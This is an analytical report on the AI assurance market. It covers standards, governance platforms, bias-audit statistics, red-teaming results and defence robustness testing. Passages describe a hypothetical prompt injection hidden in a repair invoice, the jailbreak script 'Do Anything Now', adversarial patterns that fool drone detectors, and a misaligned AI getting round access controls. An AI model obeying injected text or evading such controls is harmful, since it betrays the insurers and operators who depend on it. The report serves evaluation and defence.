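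It has since gained a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, a larger budget and more staff, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). In November 2026 the law firm advised companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools, pricing models and chatbots. DLA Piper had given similar advice in January. Governance platforms are designed to make such inventories, so stricter enforcement could help the companies that sell them as well as auditors. However, both law firms earn money from worried clients, and neither reports that more employers have started buying audits.

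### Certificates under ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a voluntary international standard for how an organisation manages AI. The organisation decides which of its activities the standard will cover, names the people responsible and assesses the risks, including the effects on individuals and society. It then chooses controls, such as rules for data or for reporting faults, and must justify leaving out any that the standard lists. It must also monitor the results, audit itself, have senior managers review the findings and fix any problems. An outside certification body can check all this and issue a certificate, which typically lasts three years, with a smaller check each year.

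The standard sets no minimum accuracy or robustness for any AI system, so a company can hold a certificate while one of its chatbots performs badly, as long as it follows its procedures for noticing and correcting the problem. Companies get certified mainly because a customer, investor or insurer asks for it. DSIT reported in its 2025 roadmap that UKAS was running a pilot to accredit the bodies that issue these certificates. A company that applies the EU's own standards is presumed to meet the matching parts of the AI Act, but a certificate doesn't carry that legal advantage. The EU's quality management standard, published in October 2026, is a separate document from this one.

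DSIT has also been developing a free alternative, a self-assessment called AI Management Essentials, which draws on ISO/IEC 42001, the AI Act and American guidance. In 2024 the department hoped to build the tool into government procurement. That would give government suppliers a reason to organise their records, though a free questionnaire may also replace some of the advice that consultants now sell.

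### Britain's plan for a profession

Britain still appears to have no general AI law. Regulators apply existing law in their own fields, such as finance or medicine. In 2024 the government promised binding requirements, but only for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful systems. Gordon expected a law towards the end of 2025. None had arrived when DSIT published its roadmap in September 2025, and techUK's June 2026 article on assurance mentions a bill on cyber resilience but no AI law. For most British companies, the legal pressure to buy AI assurance therefore comes from existing rules or from abroad. A DRCF study cited by DSIT suggests that more British buyers look to the EU Act and the New York law when they seek assurance.

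The government has focused on the quality of what suppliers sell. In the roadmap, DSIT compared three ways to improve it: certifying or registering individual assurers (which it calls professionalisation), giving a quality mark to particular processes (such as a method for auditing bias), and having UKAS accredit whole firms.

DSIT argues against certifying assurance processes partly because of the time and cost. In cybersecurity, certification under an international scheme called the Common Criteria takes six months to a year on average, and many firms have decided against it because of the price. Assurers also combine several processes differently for each client, so a client would learn little about the whole job from the certification of one process. Experts still disagree about the best methods, so certifying one could give a false impression of consensus, and would make it harder for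 a firm to switch when a better method appears.

Accrediting firms poses a similar problem, because UKAS needs standards to assess them against, and few exist. Common requirements would also be hard to write because the firms' work varies so much, from recruiting people to judge chatbots to attacking military image recognition.

Individual qualifications can start sooner. The UK Cyber Security Council, which sets standards of competence for people working in cybersecurity, offers a model. Qualifications also suit small companies, which might not be able to afford process certification. But DSIT acknowledges that professionalisation depends on training that hardly exists yet. Research with the Alan Turing Institute found that assurance providers mostly train their own AI auditors, and that newcomers have no clear route into the work.

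A qualified assurer can still run a poor test, or a good test of the wrong thing. A qualification also doesn't remove the conflict of interest created when the client chooses and pays the assurer. A code of ethics might help if assurers could lose their registration for breaking it, as doctors can, but the first British code will be voluntary.

The consortium drafting that code has a year from June 2026 to finish its first tasks, which also include mapping what information assurers need from clients. BCS leads on professional standards, and techUK represents the companies that build, buy and sell AI. The National Physical Laboratory and the government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lead on measurement and innovation. The first certificates will probably be for AI auditors, because auditing is the most mature part of the trade. Even the groundwork isn't due until mid-2027, so the plan can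 have had little effect on what customers bought in 2026.

### Outside auditors for frontier developers

American politicians have recently created a different kind of demand, for outside audits of AI developers. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The federal government has chosen a quicker but weaker approach. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The agreement implements voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January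 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors.

The EU has no equivalent, although its duties on developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The European Parliament notes that, as of October 2026, the Commission had not asked for technical standards for these models and was pointing developers to a code of practice instead.

These audits could support the research view better than anything in the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Judging whether a frontier model would deceive its supervisors may require methods that nobody has perfected, and a developer with billions in revenue can afford them. But the audits could instead become reviews of whether a company followed its own policies, which would need little new science. Either way, there are few buyers. Many more companies make hiring and lending software, but the EU lets them assess themselves.

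Few British companies look ready for the whole job. Apollo Research comes closest in skill, but it sells monitoring software and would struggle to impartially audit a developer that had bought that software. Apollo is also only partly British, because it is a public benefit corporation, which is an American legal form.

Of the five companies, Holistic AI has the clearest record of audits under a law, but comparing how often a hiring tool selects men and women is very different from judging whether a developer could stop thieves from copying its most powerful model. Mindgard's attacks might form part of a larger audit. The big accountancy firms have the staff and are used to clients of this size, but they would have to hire technical testers or work with a specialist.

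Access to models may be harder to obtain than skill. Much of Britain's experience of examining unreleased frontier models is inside AISI, a government body that doesn't compete for commercial audits. DSIT notes that AISI, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted secure enclaves, which are protected computing environments where outsiders can evaluate a model while its details stay confidential. If developers adopt them widely, a small London firm could examine a model without first persuading the developer to trust it with trade secrets. That is very unlikely to happen before the six American companies choose their auditors this month, so the Illinois audits of 2028 are a more realistic opportunity.

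## Holistic AI and governance software

Adriano Koshiyama and Emre Kazim met at University College London (UCL) in 2018, according to International Curators Forum's profile *Emre Kazim*. Kazim had a doctorate in philosophy and became a research fellow in UCL's computer science department. Koshiyama took his doctorate in computer science at UCL and also worked in Goldman Sachs's AI laboratory, according to Holistic AI's biography *Adriano Koshiyama*. They founded Holistic AI in 2020 and still run it together. AI Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) puts the head office in California, while Holistic AI's *Our Foundation* lists offices in San Francisco and in Bedford Square, near UCL.

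Holistic AI sells a governance platform to large organisations. The platform also runs technical tests, so it is a useful case for studying how much governance software measures AI systems and how much only documents them.

### One AI agent's route through the platform

Holistic AI's home page, *AI Governance that Accelerates Transformation*, illustrates the platform with an invented "claims triage agent". For example, an insurer's operations team might build such an agent to sort claims and not tell head office.

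The platform first looks for AI systems by scanning the insurer's cloud accounts, code repositories and business software with read-only access. The company calls unapproved systems "shadow AI" and says it built this feature with the drug maker GSK. According to Holistic AI's *Shadow AI Solution*, newly found systems go into a separate list with a score meant to put the most serious ones first, such as those that deal with customers or handle sensitive data. But in the company's sample screen, the highest score (90%) belongs to a tool for testing another AI system, and the explanation beside it is about how sure the software is that it has found a real project. The screen shows only demonstration data, but a buyer might ask whether the score measures how dangerous a system is or how certain the software is that it exists.

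Someone at the insurer then fills in the missing details, attaches documents and moves the agent into the main inventory, which records its owner, purpose and risk level. In the company's example, the claims agent's risk level is "high". The platform follows the EU's risk categories for AI systems and shows the results in red, amber and green, according to *Holistic AI Governance, Risk and Compliance Platform*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools. The insurer can assign the risk level largely from the agent's purpose, before anyone has tested it.

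The next step is testing, for which the company advertises more than 40 tests covering bias, robustness, privacy and hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact). A tester could check for bias by submitting the same claim twice with only the claimant's name changed. The tester could also check for a security weakness by hiding text in a repair invoice that instructs the agent to approve the payment. The platform can also map the agent's tools and data flows, which helps when a fault arises between two components that each work properly alone.

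The platform links the results to the rules they help to satisfy. The sample screen links evidence to the AI Act's article on risk management, NIST's risk framework and ISO/IEC 42001, so one robustness test could provide evidence for all three. A manager approves the agent, and the software records who did so and when.

Once the agent is running, software monitors it for data leaks, attempts to manipulate it and other problems. Holistic AI's *An End-to-End AI Governance Platform* divides this software into "Sentinel" agents, which raise alerts, and "Operative" agents, which can limit the tools an agent uses, the data it accesses and the money it spends. Finally, the platform produces reports for managers and auditors.

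Only the tests and the monitoring measure how the claims agent behaves. Discovery requires a real search, for which a questionnaire would be a poor substitute, but it shows only that the agent exists. The inventory, risk level, legal mapping, approval and report are records whose quality depends on what people enter and on the tests behind them. Customers can also set their own risk thresholds and approval rules, so a passing result may mean only that the agent stayed within limits the insurer chose.

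### A bias audit and what it leaves out

Holistic AI was one of the two busiest auditors under New York's law on hiring tools, and the central calculation in such an audit is simple. Suppose a tool screens 150 men and 150 women and selects 60 of the men and 42 of the women for interview. The selection rates are 60/150 = 40% and 42/150 = 28%. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most successful group:

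0.28 / 0.40 = 0.70

American guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below four-fifths (0.80) as evidence that a hiring procedure disadvantages the group. This tool selected 42 women and would have had to select 48 to reach that threshold.

The ratio ignores sample size. If the tool had screened only 25 men and 25 women and selected ten men and seven women, the ratio would still be 0.70. But a gap at least that large would arise by chance more than a third of the time if the tool treated both groups alike, and selecting one more woman would have raised the ratio to 0.80. With 150 people in each group, chance would produce such a gap only about 3% of the time. Conversely, a tool that selected 40% of 15,000 men and 33% of 15,000 women would pass with a ratio of 0.83, although it selected 1,050 fewer women than men and chance could hardly explain the difference.

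The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool picks suitable people. A tool that tossed a coin for each candidate would score close to 1.0 but be useless to the employer. A low ratio may come from a requirement the job really has, such as a nursing licence, or from one unrelated to the work. To tell these apart, an auditor needs evidence on whether the tool's scores predict how well people do the job.

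Averages can also hide what happens to people who belong to two groups at once. Suppose half the men and half the women in the first example are Black, the rest are white, and the tool selects candidates as follows.

| Group | Selected | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 27 of 75 | 36% |
| Black men | 33 of 75 | 44% |
| White women | 27 of 75 | 36% |
| Black women | 15 of 75 | 20% |

The totals for men and women are the same as before. By race, the tool selects 36% of white candidates and 32% of Black candidates, a ratio of 0.89, which passes comfortably. But it selects Black women at 0.45 times the rate of Black men. An auditor can calculate ratios for such combinations, but each extra division makes the groups smaller and the results less certain.

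### The open-source library

Holistic AI publishes some of its methods as a free code library that other programmers can use and inspect. The first version dealt with bias. Holistic AI's *Measuring and Mitigating Bias* lists the four-fifths rule among its measures, along with statistical tests of whether a gap could be due to chance and comparisons of how often a system wrongly rejects people from different groups. Users can therefore address some of the objections to the impact ratio with the library, if they choose the right measures and have data on who was actually suitable.

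It also offers ways to reduce bias at three stages. Before training, it can change how much each example counts, so that a model trained on past hiring decisions gives more weight to the women who succeeded. During training, it can change how the model learns. After training, it can adjust the outputs, which is useful if the customer can't retrain the model.

In October 2024 the company launched a rebuilt version, which Holistic AI (2024) presented as a tool for eliminating bias and improving explainability. Holistic AI's *Towards open and responsible AI* describes it as also covering robustness, security and efficacy (how well a system does its job), with tutorials and datasets for comparing new methods. Of the company's products, this is the closest to shareable safety knowledge, although much of it packages methods researchers had already published.

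The holisticai library had a small following. In February 2025, two years after the code appeared on the software-sharing site GitHub, RepositoryStats' *holistic-ai / holisticai* counted 85 users who had bookmarked it and 20 copies made for further work. These figures exclude people who only installed the library.

### Do governance tools use harmful measures?

DSIT's warning that 38% of AI governance tools use or mention measures that could lead to harm comes from *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a study for the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group. *Risky Analysis* examined more than 30 tools and related documents, mainly from governments and international organisations, of which 18 fully met its definition of a governance tool. Seven of the 18, a little under 39%, mentioned, recommended or used at least one of three methods that academic research had criticised.

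One was the four-fifths rule, which software makers have copied into tools for other countries and for decisions unrelated to hiring. The other two, SHAP and LIME, are methods for explaining a model's individual decisions. SHAP uses a formula from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a team. It might attribute a rejected loan mostly to a low income and slightly to a recent change of address. The result depends partly on which factors the analyst includes. In one survey, many data scientists who used SHAP couldn't accurately say what its numbers meant. LIME makes small random changes to a case, records how the model's output changes and fits a simpler model to the results. Because the changes are random, a second run on the same case can give a different explanation.

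"Harmful" here means that the research literature gives reasons to expect misleading results, especially outside the setting a method was made for. Kaye and Dixon did not look for people whom the seven tools had harmed. The test for inclusion was also broad. An American government framework counted because its examples of guidance included AI Fairness 360, a toolkit with a method based on the 80% threshold. The OECD's entire catalogue counted as one tool because 15 of its entries featured such methods. The 38% is therefore the share of a small sample of mostly official guidance that pointed readers to disputed methods, and it can't be used to estimate how many commercial products do damage.

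The study did not assess Holistic AI's platform or library. The library has a page in the OECD catalogue, OECD's *Holistic AI Open Source Library*, but it is not one of the 15 entries the researchers named. It would probably count as flawed by their criteria because it includes the four-fifths rule. The rule is easier to defend in an American hiring audit, the use it was written for, although the head of the US employment regulator warned in 2023 against relying on it alone. The company's own tutorial applies the rule's 0.8 threshold outside hiring, to a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year. Although the tutorial is a teaching exercise, it borrows the rule in the way Kaye and Dixon criticise.

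In *The well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Dixon says her main worry is that faulty measures lead to poor corrections. In the hiring example, if the employer adds six women chosen at random to the interview list, the ratio rises to exactly 0.80 and the tool passes, but it is no better at assessing the next group of candidates.

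### Red-teaming with 37 prompts

Holistic AI also sells red-teaming and published several results in early 2025. Its *Red Teaming & Jailbreaking Audit Library* covers four models, and its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet adds OpenAI's o1 for comparison. The company tested each model with 37 jailbreaks, and for all but Grok-3 it also published a score on a larger set of 237 prompts.

| Model | Jailbreaks resisted | Safe responses overall |
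|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37 of 37 | 237 of 237 |
| OpenAI o1 | 37 of 37 | 232 of 237 |
| ChatGPT 4.5 | 36 of 37 | 236 of 237 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 12 of 37 | 210 of 237 |
| Grok-3 | 1 of 37 | Not published |

The overall scores depend heavily on the mix of prompts. If the 237 prompts include the 37 jailbreaks, as the figures suggest, jailbreaks produced 25 of DeepSeek R1's 27 unsafe responses. On the other 200 prompts, R1 gave two unsafe responses and o1 gave five. Companies worried mainly about ordinary users would therefore draw quite different conclusions than companies worried about attackers.

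The jailbreaks included well-known scripts such as "Do Anything Now", which tells a model to play a character without rules. Another model classified the responses as safe or unsafe, and human reviewers checked its work. Holistic AI concluded that businesses could deploy Claude 3.7 "with confidence", but also recommended further audits. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the most secure model yet* (2025) reported the result.

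Thirty-seven prompts were too few to justify that confidence. If 8% of all possible jailbreaks worked against a model, 37 picked at random would all fail about one time in 20. These prompts weren't picked at random, and developers can train their models to refuse well-known jailbreaks. The audits did give buyers a quick comparison, and the enormous gap between Claude and Grok-3 was worth knowing about. But they also served as advertising, and the Claude report ends with an invitation to book a demonstration. The company's newer red-teaming product also tests agents, which is harder because an agent can do damage through its tools even when its words look harmless.

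### A platform for insurers

Public money helped Holistic AI adapt its software for insurers. Innovate UK Business Connect's *Building trust in AI* (2026) reports that a government grant first funded a feasibility study. The study brought together a group of partners and produced a report on the industry's main risks and what insurers wanted from such software. A second phase, worth about £1.12 million, developed the platform and tested it with people in the industry. The platform is designed to find AI systems, give each a risk score, monitor them and report on them, much as the company's general platform does.

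The original idea seems to have been more ambitious. A list of grants in BusinessCloud describes a risk management platform "for insurance product creation", which suggests that insurers would use the scores to design and price cover for AI failures. That could help safety a lot, because a company with a badly tested agent would pay a higher premium and so have a financial reason to fix the agent. But to set that premium, an insurer needs to know how often systems with a given score cause losses, and there is little past data on this.

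The 2026 case study still mentions "pathways to insurance", but most of it is about helping insurers control the AI they use themselves. It names no insurer that has bought the platform and no policy priced with the platform's scores. It describes the company as ready to sell the product now that both phases are finished. The project is therefore evidence that the British government would pay to develop such a tool, but it provides little evidence about demand from insurers.

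### What known customers bought

Koshiyama's company biography lists Allegis, Mapfre, Michelin, Unilever and Wikimedia as customers. Holistic AI also lists case studies in which it assessed Starling Bank's face verification of new customers and audited MindBridge's AI for financial auditing. Both were assessments of particular systems, so the company does more than paperwork.

The clearest statement of a motive comes from an unnamed senior IT leader at Allegis, a recruitment group. Holistic AI's *Auditing Wikipedia Under the Digital Services Act* quotes this person praising the platform for "managing AI risk and regulatory compliance" and for helping to build trust with senior leaders, customers and partners. The motive sounds like a mixture of compliance and reputation, although companies choose flattering quotations for their websites.

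Holistic AI's job with the best public record was an audit of Wikipedia, which was not really an AI audit. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest websites to pay for a yearly independent audit of how they handle complaints, illegal content and wider risks to society. Holistic AI completed Wikipedia's first in December 2024 for the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs the site. *Responsibilities and liabilities as a "Very Large Online Platform"* (Bri, HaeB and colleagues, 2024), published in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, reports that Wikipedia passed. The auditors found a minor breach because the terms of use were not available in every official language of eight EU countries. They also recommended separate terms for the EU. The foundation answered that it would review its existing terms to make them less centred on the United States.

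This was useful legal work, and a foundation lawyer thanked the company for taking the time to understand how Wikipedia's volunteers govern the site. The work did not add to knowledge about how to make AI safe, which nobody had asked the company to do.

### Safer systems or better records

An insurer can't test, repair or switch off an agent it doesn't know it has. Holistic AI's *End-to-End AI Governance, Enterprise Clarity* uses this point to argue for discovery. It is the best argument that governance software improves safety. Once the claims agent is in the inventory, a security team can find the weakness in how it reads invoices before a fraudster does. The platform's limits on working agents would also restrict a misaligned AI, as ordinary access controls would, although a very capable one might get round them.

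The most useful features are also the hardest to adopt. The company says that discovery needs no changes to a customer's code, but the controls on working agents run through a software kit, which the customer's developers presumably have to build into each agent. A busy insurer might therefore make the inventory and never add the controls.

The opposing argument starts from the company's promise of faster approval. The company says that manual governance delays each AI system by 8 to 16 weeks, and that projects once stuck for months now get approved in days. Some of that time was no doubt wasted on chasing documents, but a manager who buys the platform to get a project approved has little reason to add a test that the project may fail.

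Outside auditors don't necessarily correct this. In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel (2025) reviewed most of the first audit reports under the DSA, the law that also governed the Wikipedia audit, though he does not discuss Holistic AI's report. He found that the big accountancy firms mostly checked procedures. Ernst & Young relied on Facebook's own definitions of vague legal terms such as "promptly". Although the law gives auditors access to the relevant data, Ernst & Young also declined to give any opinion on the design or operation of the algorithms at the platforms it audited, and KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements. FTI Consulting, which audited X, tested more and reported more faults, so the law did allow a tougher audit.

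The published evidence better supports the view that the platform mainly produces records. Holistic AI says it has assured more than 100 AI projects and 20,000 algorithms, but alongside those totals it does not say how many systems customers repaired or withdrew as a result.

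## Advai and robustness testing for British defence

Advai, founded in 2020, runs customers' AI systems and tries to make them fail, a part of assurance that governance platforms can leave out. Its chief executive, David Sully, describes the business as "We don't make AI - we break it." Most of the work Advai is known for has been for British defence.

The Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA), a government body that funds new defence technology, began paying for Advai's research that same year. DASA's *Breaking AI to Make it Better*, a case study from April 2025, describes the first projects as work on methods for attacking and defending software that recognises images or processes language. Advai looked for changes that would confuse a model but that a person wouldn't notice. DASA was writing about its own investment and gave no test results or contract values.

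### Patterns that mislead a camera

Advai's next project was with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's research arm. An adversarial example normally alters the image file, but an enemy in the field can't access that file and can only change what the camera sees, for instance by covering a vehicle with fabric printed with a pattern. This is harder than altering the file because the pattern has to keep working as the camera moves, the light changes and the fabric creases. Sully says such a pattern might make a drone misidentify a van as a tree or fail to detect it.

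By April 2025 Advai was finishing a second phase for Dstl. Sully told DASA that the company could now make such patterns without access to the model's inner workings, and make them look like existing patterns so they don't stand out to people. Without published success rates, we can't tell how often the patterns work outdoors.

The same research could serve both assurance and camouflage. Dstl could attack British detectors to find their weaknesses before an enemy does, and the army could hide its own vehicles from enemy drones. Either way, the ministry has a good reason to keep the patterns secret, since an enemy that obtained them could train its detectors against them. Advai may therefore learn a lot from this work that never becomes public.

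Advai also agreed in February 2024 to teach the army about attacks on AI, according to its *Company News*. It tested models from several suppliers side by side for the Royal Navy, with help from the Accelerated Capability Environment, a Home Office unit. The ministry describes this as its first independent comparison of that kind.

### How a robustness test works

Suppose the army wants software that finds vehicles in drone images. The testers first define which vehicles it must find, from what height, over what ground, in what weather and at what time of day. A detector that fails in snow may be fine for a desert, so a score means little without these conditions. The Ministry of Defence set out its own rules on this in JSP 936, the AI directive it issued in 2024 (*Laying the Groundwork*, Ministry of Defence, 2025). According to *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026),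 by the American think tank CSIS, the directive calls for tests across the intended conditions, at their edges and on inputs outside them.

The testers then take pictures with known answers and apply natural changes, such as blur, rain, poor light or rotation. Each change must keep the right answer the same and be something the drone could encounter. Turning a picture upside down is a fair test for a drone, which can approach a van from any direction, but an unrealistic one for a camera fixed to a lamp post. Simulating rain is much easier than waiting for a storm, but the simulation may leave out droplets on the lens, so the testers should check some results against real footage.

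Next they search for worst-case changes, because random changes can miss a weakness that a deliberate search finds quickly. They set a limit on, for example, how strong the blur may be or how much of a vehicle a pattern may cover, and software searches within that limit for a change that makes the detector give a wrong answer.

The fourth step is to find how strong each change can get before performance fails. If the army needs 90% and the detector drops below that in moderate rain, then moderate rain marks one limit of its safe range. Advai (2024) similarly says its tools find "reliable operating boundaries" and give early warning of trouble. Such tools could warn a drone's operator when the weather becomes too bad to trust the detector.

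Mapping all of a model's failures is hard because conditions can combine in so many ways. Five conditions with ten levels each give 100,000 combinations, so testers have to sample them and may miss a few in which the model fails, such as white vans on wet roads at dusk.

Finally, the developer repairs the detector, often by training it on pictures like the ones it got wrong. The testers then need new pictures and a new search, because the detector may have learned to handle the old pictures without getting better in general. They also need to repeat the tests it passed before, because training for rain, for example, can make a detector worse in sunshine.

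### One detector, three scores

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a system still handles correctly under the worst permitted change. Suppose there are *n* test pictures, *x*ᵢ is one of them and *y*ᵢ is its right answer. The testers permit a set of changes *D*, which includes leaving the picture alone, and *d*(*x*ᵢ) is the picture after change *d*. For a detector *f*:

robust accuracy = (number of pictures where *f*(*d*(*x*ᵢ)) = *y*ᵢ for every *d* in *D*) / *n*

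A picture counts only if the detector gets it right under every permitted change. Here are results for an invented detector on 1,000 pictures.

| Test | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 950 | 95% |
| The same pictures in simulated rain | 800 | 80% |
| The worst permitted change for each picture | 350 | 35% |

The drop to 35% can come from several changes that each do limited damage. Suppose the testers permit ten changes, one of which is rain. Rain makes the detector fail on 150 of the 950 pictures it got right. Each of the other nine makes it fail on a different 50, so it scores 90% under each of them. Together the ten changes cause failures on 150 + (9 × 50) = 600 pictures, which leaves 350 that the detector gets right under every change. A report that listed the ten scores separately would show none below 80%.

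The relevant score depends on the weather and on whether an enemy is trying to fool the detector. If it rains on one flight in five and nobody interferes, the army should expect an accuracy of about (0.8 × 95%) + (0.2 × 80%) = 92%. An enemy who could choose the worst change for every picture would reduce it to 35%. Accuracy against a real enemy would probably fall somewhere in between, since real enemies can't control the weather and may never have seen the detector. The 35% is best read as a measure of how much an enemy could exploit.

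The score may also be too high. A picture counts as safe if the search misses a damaging change, so a weak search inflates the score. A supplier that tests its own detector has a reason not to search too hard. A buyer comparing several suppliers needs somebody to run the same search on all of them.

### The AI Model Arena

The Ministry of Defence's *Launching the AI Model Arena*, published on 10 November 2025, announced a service for assessing AI models. Advai developed the Arena with the Defence AI Centre, which promotes AI across the armed forces, and the government's National Security Strategic Investment Fund. The ministry expected to assess up to 100 models at once and pass the best to its procurement teams.

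According to *The AI Model Arena* (2025), which Fawcett wrote for Advai, the company and the customer choose a task, such as detecting objects or retrieving information, and design tests for it. Suppliers submit trained models through a common interface, every model takes the same tests, and the results appear on a leaderboard. A ministry spokesperson told DSEI Gateway that this would let small companies quickly show what their software can do (*UK to launch AI Model Arena to support suppliers*, 2025).

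The ministry lists four things the Arena measures. Fawcett defines three of them and mentions performance separately. The last column applies them to the drone example.

| Category | What it asks | Possible test of a vehicle detector |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | How well does the model do the task? | Share of vehicles found in clear pictures |
| Reliability | Is it consistent in normal conditions? | Whether it keeps recognising one van as the drone circles |
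| Robustness | Is it consistent in unusual conditions? | Heavy rain, glare or a dirty lens |
| Security | Is it consistent when somebody attacks it? | Misleading patterns on a vehicle |

"Robustness" is narrower here than in most research, where it usually covers deliberate manipulation too.

The Arena puts every model through identical tests and ranks the results, which is what most people mean by a benchmark. Fawcett denies that it is one, because ordinary benchmarks use fixed sets of data while the Arena uses realistic scenarios. That difference is smaller than he suggests, and the Arena will be better than other benchmarks only if its scenarios are better. Fawcett rightly warns that developers can train models to do well on known tests. This could happen with the Arena too, because it gives suppliers feedback to help them improve. If suppliers may resubmit their models, Advai will have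 to keep some pictures secret and replace them often.

Advai also has to stay neutral between companies it may know well. In 2023, for example, it announced a technology partnership with Adarga, another British AI company. If an Advai partner or client entered the Arena, the other suppliers would want to know who designed the tests and who could see the pictures in advance. Automatic scoring only partly addresses this, because somebody still has to choose what to score.

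The Arena went live in March 2026, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence*. Its clearest known use so far is a competition that the Ministry of Defence advertised on 3 September in its *UK4 Notice*. The task is to detect military objects from autonomous drones that operate over land as part of a swarm. The sponsor is the Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, which the government announced in June and gave £100 million, according to the ministry's *Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID)*. Stotles' *UK4 Notice*, a commercial listing of the same tender, values it at £2.5 million. That money appears to be for the companies that build the detectors, so it does not show what Advai earns.

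The first stage was due to run from 16 September to 11 October. The second, in which suppliers work with military users and more realistic data, was due to start three days later and end on 30 October. Such a short gap would be difficult without automatic testing, so the Arena may at least be providing the speed the ministry wanted. The third stage is planned for early 2027. The ministry doesn't seem to have published any scores or named any winners, so there is no public evidence yet that the Arena picks the models that work best in the field.

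### What a ranking can't show

A leaderboard's order depends on how much each test counts. Suppose a rival to the invented detector scores 90% on clean pictures, 86% in rain and 60% in the worst case. If the three tests count equally, the rival wins by 79% to 70%. If clean pictures count for 85%, rain for 10% and the worst case for 5%, the first detector wins by about 91% to 88%. Neither weighting is wrong, but the second suits an army that expects little interference, an assumption that would be hard to justify in a war.

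A ranking is also only relative, and the winner may still be too unreliable to use, so the ministry needs a minimum standard as well. A detector is only one part of a drone. Its pictures come from a particular camera, perhaps over a poor radio link, and other software or a tired operator acts on its output. The security researchers Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026) note in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* that competitions like the Arena's make it hard to test AI once it is part of a larger system.

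CSIS warns that a system that tested well before purchase can fail six months into use, as the data shifts or opponents adapt. In 2026 it found that the Arena was still a pilot, with no permanent funding, published plan or defined route for using its results to monitor systems in service. If the detector scored 80% in simulated rain before purchase, for example, a drop to 65% on real flights should trigger a new test, but somebody has to be responsible for comparing the two scores.

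People may also start using a system for something the test never covered. Hogan Lovells describes a hypothetical case in which the armed forces buy a tool to help analysts sort sensor data, and its output later feeds into a decision about where to send a drone. A good test score for sorting sensor data is weak evidence that the tool is reliable enough to inform that decision.

In its announcement, the Ministry of Defence places the Arena before the "more comprehensive testing" that comes ahead of deployment, which is a sensible role for a quick comparison. But it also promises that the approach will "ultimately deliver the same insight as more intensive review techniques". Nothing published so far supports that promise, and a busy procurement team could take it as permission to skip the slower tests.

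### Why defence buys outside testing

The paper by Karner and colleagues is the best source on how much British defence needs companies like Advai. It comes from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI. The researchers held 15 interviews with government representatives and industry suppliers between August and October 2025. So few interviews can show why organisations buy testing, but not how much they spend on it.

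Several interviewees called third-party testing "critical" to defence because the armed forces lack the staff and money to do all of it themselves. The paper attributes this view to public-sector participants, so it doesn't come only from companies that sell testing. Some also distrusted developers' assessments of their own systems. One described a possible arrangement in which the government sets the standards, outside companies test against them, and the government then checks the system itself or pays someone independent to do so.

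The intelligence agencies do most of their own testing because they adopted AI early, when there was hardly any outside market, and had people with the right skills. They use outside tools mainly for specialised tasks. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, has released one of its own tools, Bailo, for anyone to use. It stores AI models with their records and sends each one through a technical review and a policy review. So an agency that does secret work can still share a method, at least when the method reveals nothing about its targets.

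Secrecy still makes suppliers' work difficult. They often can't see a system's training data or find out exactly how the armed forces will use the system, and some work is open only to staff and sites with security clearance. Police interviewees said they tended to return to the same few vetted companies. If the armed forces do likewise, that helps Advai, which already has a record with them, and hurts newcomers who may have better methods.

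Procurement is also slow. One interviewee said that if the ministry buys AI the way it buys tanks, "you'll get one model a decade". The ministry has since tried to speed up. According to CSIS, since April 2026 software and AI have had a procurement route meant to take three months; contracts worth more than £20 million previously took six and a half years on average. Coulter (2026) reported in *Can the UK roll out military AI at startup speed?* that start-up founders and investors were still doubtful about the ministry's pace in June.

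Short-term funding may do the most damage to research. Much of the money for autonomous systems won't arrive until 2027, and a company that doesn't know whether a project will continue after its pilot has little reason to invest in better methods. Karner and colleagues add that a small company may be unable to take on a project if it can't keep the rights to the tool it develops. The ministry does sign long contracts for other kinds of testing, which make Advai's pilot look precarious by comparison. QinetiQ, a large defence company, tests military equipment at 16 of the ministry's sites under a long-term agreement, and the government announced a £1.5 billion contract for such work in May 2025.

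Much of the work these buyers want is applied security and reliability. They want AI that gives them an advantage, doesn't kill the wrong people and does what the seller promised. Compliance also plays a part. Interviewees said JSP 936 had helped focus conversations about assurance. But the directive calls for evidence of how a system behaves at and beyond its limits, which is difficult to produce without running the system.

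### Domestic capability and a single customer

Sully argues that Britain needs its own companies that can test AI. He told DASA that most leading research now happens inside private companies, "behind closed doors rather than in universities", so assurance will fall behind unless the government supports firms like his. He wants Advai to become the largest company in AI assurance and to remain a "sovereign UK entity". He gains if ministers agree, but his basic point is sound, because a country that can't test the foreign models it buys has to take the seller's word for what they do.

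techUK's guest article *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* (2026) makes the same case with an American example. In February 2026 the US military faced losing access to an Anthropic system it had come to depend on. Anthropic considered current AI too unreliable for autonomous weapons, the US government disagreed, and the article blames the lack of an independent way to settle the matter. Testing could have helped with the question of reliability, but it would not have given the military a substitute for the system or decided who gets to choose how the armed forces use one. The argument also supports a public laboratory as well as it does a private company. One of Karner and colleagues' interviewees was uneasy about any assurance process developed wholly "outside of Crown control".

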